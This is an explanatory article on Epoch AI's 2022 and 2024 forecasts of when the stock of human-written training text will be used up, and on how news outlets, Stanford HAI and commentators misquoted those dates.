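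Growth in the disclosed figures has since slowed. Meta's Llama 4, also from April 2025, used 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek (2026) trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 and 33 trillion, and in the same year Microsoft AI used 30 trillion in the main phase of training and 3.55 trillion in later ones. Microsoft AI avoided AI-generated text in the main phase, which shows that a developer can still assemble a dataset of this size from human work. These figures count tokens processed, and the number of distinct tokens may be lower. Epoch AI's list includes one much larger figure, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It gives that figure without explanation and lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model released on the same day, so this is weak evidence that anyone has assembled a dataset that large.

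Growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens, the largest training sets should have reached about 130 trillion by December 2026. The disclosed sets are far smaller, but close to what the computation-based projection would suggest. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the 2024 formula, a compute-optimal run of that size needs 41 trillion tokens. Using the full stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times more. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows about fivefold a year, which would allow a run that large around 2028, three years after Grok 4.

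The largest training sets may well be secret. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers who release their models' weights are more open about size. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 27 such releases and found that 23 met their standard for stating the amount of data, but only two met it for the mix of languages and none for the mix of subjects. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how much of a training set is filtered web data and how much comes from curated corpora.

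Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the stock or the date, and Stanford HAI's 2026 report still cites 2026–2032. If the undisclosed training sets are no larger than Qwen3's and growth resumes at 2.4 times a year, training sets will reach 300 trillion tokens in the first half of 2029.

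## How the forecasts were quoted before and after the revision

News reports of the two forecasts usually gave the year 2026 rather than the median dates, which were 2024 in the first forecast and 2028 in the second. In the 2022 forecast, 2026 was just past the latest likely date for running out of high-quality text, while in the 2024 forecast it was the earliest likely date for using up all the usable public text.

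### "Before 2026" and "as early as 2026"

Epoch AI was the first to emphasize 2026. In the summary of their 2022 blog post, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that high-quality language data would run out "before 2026". They gave no median and omitted the "likely" used in the paper's abstract. Journalists who repeated this wording were quoting the forecast as Epoch had presented it.

The legal scholar Rita Matulionyte quoted the forecast in 2023 in The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI by 2026*. She kept the words "high-quality", the condition that current trends continue, and the later range for low-quality text, but the headline omits all three. In November 2023, Inquirer Technology's *Experts warn AI is running out of training data* opened by warning that AI systems "may soon run out of data for training", perhaps by 2026. That date was for high-quality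 text. Epoch AI then estimated that there was about 80 times as much low-quality text, enough to last into the 2030s.

Other reports kept the category but changed the meaning of the date. Soon after the paper came out, MIT Technology Review wrote that developers might use up the usual kinds of training text "as early as 2026", in a passage reproduced on the website Digital Scholarship. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* has "as soon as 2026". Both phrases turn "before 2026" from a latest date into an earliest one. The 2022 model gave high-quality text less than a 5% chance of lasting into 2026, so the date that readers of The Week would have taken for the worst case was later than almost all the dates the model predicted.

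Ausick (2022), in *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil*, quoted the full range for when high-quality text would run out, "between 2023 and 2027", from the paper's key takeaways. He also gave the range for the size of the high-quality stock. His headline compares the paper's other forecast, that low-quality text would run out by 2050 at the latest, with an estimate that oil would last until 2052.

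### An old forecast in the news

The forecast returned to the news in April 2024, 17 months after it was published. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reprinted the 2022 medians and 90% intervals and warned that developers "could deplete the stock of high-quality language data by 2024". The table is labeled "Epoch, 2023", which made the numbers look a year newer than they were. The Information then wrote that high-quality text would probably run out "sometime this year" and that language models might "soon hit a quality wall", but added that there was evidence for a less worrying view.

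"2024" was a better summary of the 2022 paper than "2026" because it was the median estimate. But Epoch AI was already revising that estimate. Stanford HAI's chapter doesn't mention the revision, although Epoch AI was one of the index's data providers.

The change became public within days. In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, a report for the news site Semafor, Quach (2024) asked Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, about the prediction. Sevilla told her that a new paper was coming and that he expected there to be enough public text "five or six years from now". He said Epoch AI had become "less sure" that developers needed to train only on high-quality data. He thought broader kinds of text might be less useful but still good enough to keep up the pace of scaling, which had made the group "a bit more optimistic".

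Sevilla was describing lost confidence in the old category. He didn't claim that web text was as good as curated text, and in the quoted remarks he didn't mention repeated passes over the same data, the other main reason for the later date. His estimate of five or six years pointed to 2029 or 2030, a little later than the median of 2028 that Epoch AI published in June. The growth rates in the article also differ slightly from those in the paper. Sevilla said training data was growing by 200% a year, which means it triples, while the paper gives 2.4 times a year.

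Quach's own explanation of the shift was less accurate. She wrote that the analysts had at first considered only text that people had edited for accuracy, such as news and Wikipedia pages. The original forecast already counted web text, which made up about half of its high-quality category.

### The same year at the other end of the range

On June 6, 2024, the Associated Press reported the new forecast in a story that many outlets carried. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, gave the range correctly as "sometime between 2026 and 2032", or roughly the turn of the decade. The outlets then chose different headlines:

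- PBS ended its headline with "as early as 2026".
- The Star's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written* (2024) left out the year.
- MoneySense's *Will the AI "gold rush" last?* summarized the story as "by the end of the decade".
- Fortune warned of a bottleneck that "could spell disaster for Google and Meta", and added the subheading "A 2- to 8-year cliff" to the text by O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*.

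PBS's wording was accurate, since 2026 was now the early end of the forecast range. MIT Technology Review had used the same wording, inaccurately, for the 2022 paper. Someone who saw both reports would have had no reason to think the forecast had changed.

Under the 2022 model, the chance of running out of high-quality text before 2026 was more than 95%. Under the 2024 model, the chance of using the whole merged stock, a much larger body of text, before 2026 was about 10%, if the 80% interval leaves equal shares on either side.

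O'Brien mentioned the earlier paper, which he said had forecast "a more imminent 2026 cutoff of high-quality text data". This must have puzzled some readers, because the revised range also begins in 2026. The comparison makes sense only to someone who knows that 2026 was the latest date in the earlier forecast and the earliest in the revised one.

To explain the change, he wrote that developers had learned to make better use of their data and sometimes to "overtrain" on the same sources several times. This confuses repeated passes, which make the stock last longer, with overtraining, which uses it up sooner. He also didn't mention the evidence that filtered web text could replace most curated text.

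Four days later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that language models "could run out of fresh data by 2026", which presents the earliest year in the forecast range as the forecast. It also misstated the growth rates, reporting that computation was growing at four times the rate of the data. O'Brien had reported that training data was growing about 2.5 times a year and computation about 4 times a year.

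Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* mixed results from the 2022 and 2024 papers. The article gives the new range of 2026 to 2032 and describes the new method of counting web pages. It then attributes to the same study the predictions that high-quality information would run out "before 2032 at the latest", low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The ranges for low-quality text and images come from the 2022 paper, and the 2024 paper doesn't give separate dates for high- and low-quality text. The phrase "at the latest" also leaves out the roughly 10% chance of a date after 2032 in the 2024 model.

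Live Science may have taken the old dates from The Conversation. It quotes Matulionyte's article there, and both articles put ChatGPT's training data at 570 gigabytes, or about 300 billion words, an unlikely figure because it leaves less than two bytes per word.

"All of the internet's written knowledge" is an exaggeration too. By Epoch AI's central estimates, a model at full utilization would train on about a fifth of the text on the indexed web, which holds about a sixth of all text online. By the same estimates, the word "most" in The Economist's headline *AI firms will soon exhaust most of the internet's data* is also an overstatement.

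### "Peak data" and the new dates

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gave the clearest popular explanation of the revision a year later. It identified 2026–2032 as an 80% interval and gave both main reasons for the change, the performance of filtered web data and training on the same data more than once. But it also said the new projections "differ slightly" from the old ones. The central estimate of the stock had grown from about 11 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, and the old 90% interval for high-quality text ended before the new 80% interval began. The change looks slight only if the old forecast is taken to be 2026, as it was popularly quoted, but Stanford HAI gave the old date as 2024.

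The same pages contain two other mistakes. They describe a chart as showing the "total effective stock", but its bars are raw totals, such as 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, not adjusted for quality or repetition. They also attribute the growth of dataset sizes to the number of people who put content on the internet. In Epoch AI's model, those people add to the stock of text, but developers decide how much of it to train on.

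Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reported that leading AI researchers, not named in that passage, had said that the pool of high-quality human text and web data "has been exhausted", a state known as "peak data". This claim is much stronger than Epoch AI's forecast, which the next lines give as a range of 2026 to 2032, "under certain assumptions".

These two claims are hard to reconcile. If developers had already exhausted the pool, full utilization would have come at or before the beginning of Epoch AI's range. The largest well-documented training sets hold only about a third of the distinct tokens that Epoch AI's central figures imply are usable, though secret ones may be larger. "Peak data" could also be true in the narrower sense that developers have already collected the best easily available text and each further trillion tokens helps less. But that would be a claim about diminishing returns,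 while Epoch AI's forecast is about when demand will match the total stock of usable text.

In *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on the 2026 index, Verhulst (2026) merged the claims. He wrote that the world may be approaching peak data, and that depletion could come "as early as sometime between 2026 and 2032". The meaning of "as early as" is unclear here, because the range already includes the late outcomes. He also slightly changed the attribution, from Stanford HAI's "one set of projections" to "some projections".

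The forecast has also been used to argue for buying data. In *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("Competition among large models enters its second half"), an October article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) cites Epoch AI as saying that good public text written by people will be nearly exhausted between 2026 and 2032 at the current rate of use. The article uses this to help explain why investors value Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, at more than $3.5 billion.

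A writer can accurately attach "high-quality" to the new dates, as 姚 does, if the term means good enough for training. In the blog post for the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues describe their estimate as including only data "sufficiently high-quality to be used for training". The term is a mistake when the writer means the narrower category of 2022 and supposes that a second, larger stock of low-quality text will remain afterwards, as Live Science did.

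### Running out of text and running out of progress

Most of the errors in these reports are of four kinds.

| Error | Example | What Epoch AI had forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The edge of a range becomes the forecast | The Washington Times: "by 2026" | 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028 |
| Old categories appear with new dates | Live Science: low-quality text lasts until 2030–2050 | One stock and one range of dates |
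| An outdated forecast appears as current | The Information: "sometime this year" | A 2022 estimate that Epoch AI was already revising |
| Using all the text means that AI stops improving | Inquirer Technology: existing AI tools get worse | Slower progress if developers find no substitute |

The fourth error matters most because it changes what the forecast is about. Inquirer Technology warned that a shortage might "reduce the capabilities of existing AI tools", but a trained model doesn't lose abilities when its developer runs out of new text. A personal blog post from shortly before the revised paper, cadence.moe's *The internet has run out of training data* (2024), argues more bluntly from AI companies' deals with social media sites that models "cannot get any better after that". Verhulst suggests more mildly that AI may be approaching a "structural ceiling".

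Epoch AI's researchers somewhat encouraged this reading. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck" and that developers who hit it could no longer scale up their models efficiently. Pablo Villalobos told Live Science that he would expect "a relative stagnation" if companies used all available data and made no further advances in data efficiency. Even then, he expected models to improve slowly as researchers found new methods and people wrote new text.

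But Villalobos also thought scarcity was unlikely to hold AI back that much. If companies could train on private data, and it proved as useful as public web text, he thought the leading ones would probably have enough until the end of the decade. After that, electricity, training costs and the supply of hardware might be more pressing limits. Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told O'Brien that developers don't necessarily need ever larger models, because they can also make progress by training models for particular tasks.

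More recent evidence suggests that better text can partly substitute for more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training dataset and a published recipe for building a model from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12 times as much computation, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times as much.

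By the formula in the 2024 paper, a compute-optimal run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens, so the later datasets probably helped because their text was better rather than more plentiful. The experiment's conditions are far from those of the forecast, since the training run for Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much computation. A developer that needs nearly all the usable text also can't be as selective as one that needs 6 billion tokens. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can improve only while their training sets grow.

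### How to quote each paper accurately

This sentence summarizes the 2022 paper accurately: "In 2022 Epoch AI forecast that, if trends continued, the largest training sets would match the stock of high-quality text around 2024, and almost certainly before 2026." A writer using it today would need to add that Epoch AI has since replaced the forecast.

In a 2024 paper, Epoch AI forecast that if trends continued, training a single model would eventually take as much text as the usable public stock could supply. It predicted with 80% confidence that this would happen between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or sooner if developers overtrained heavily.
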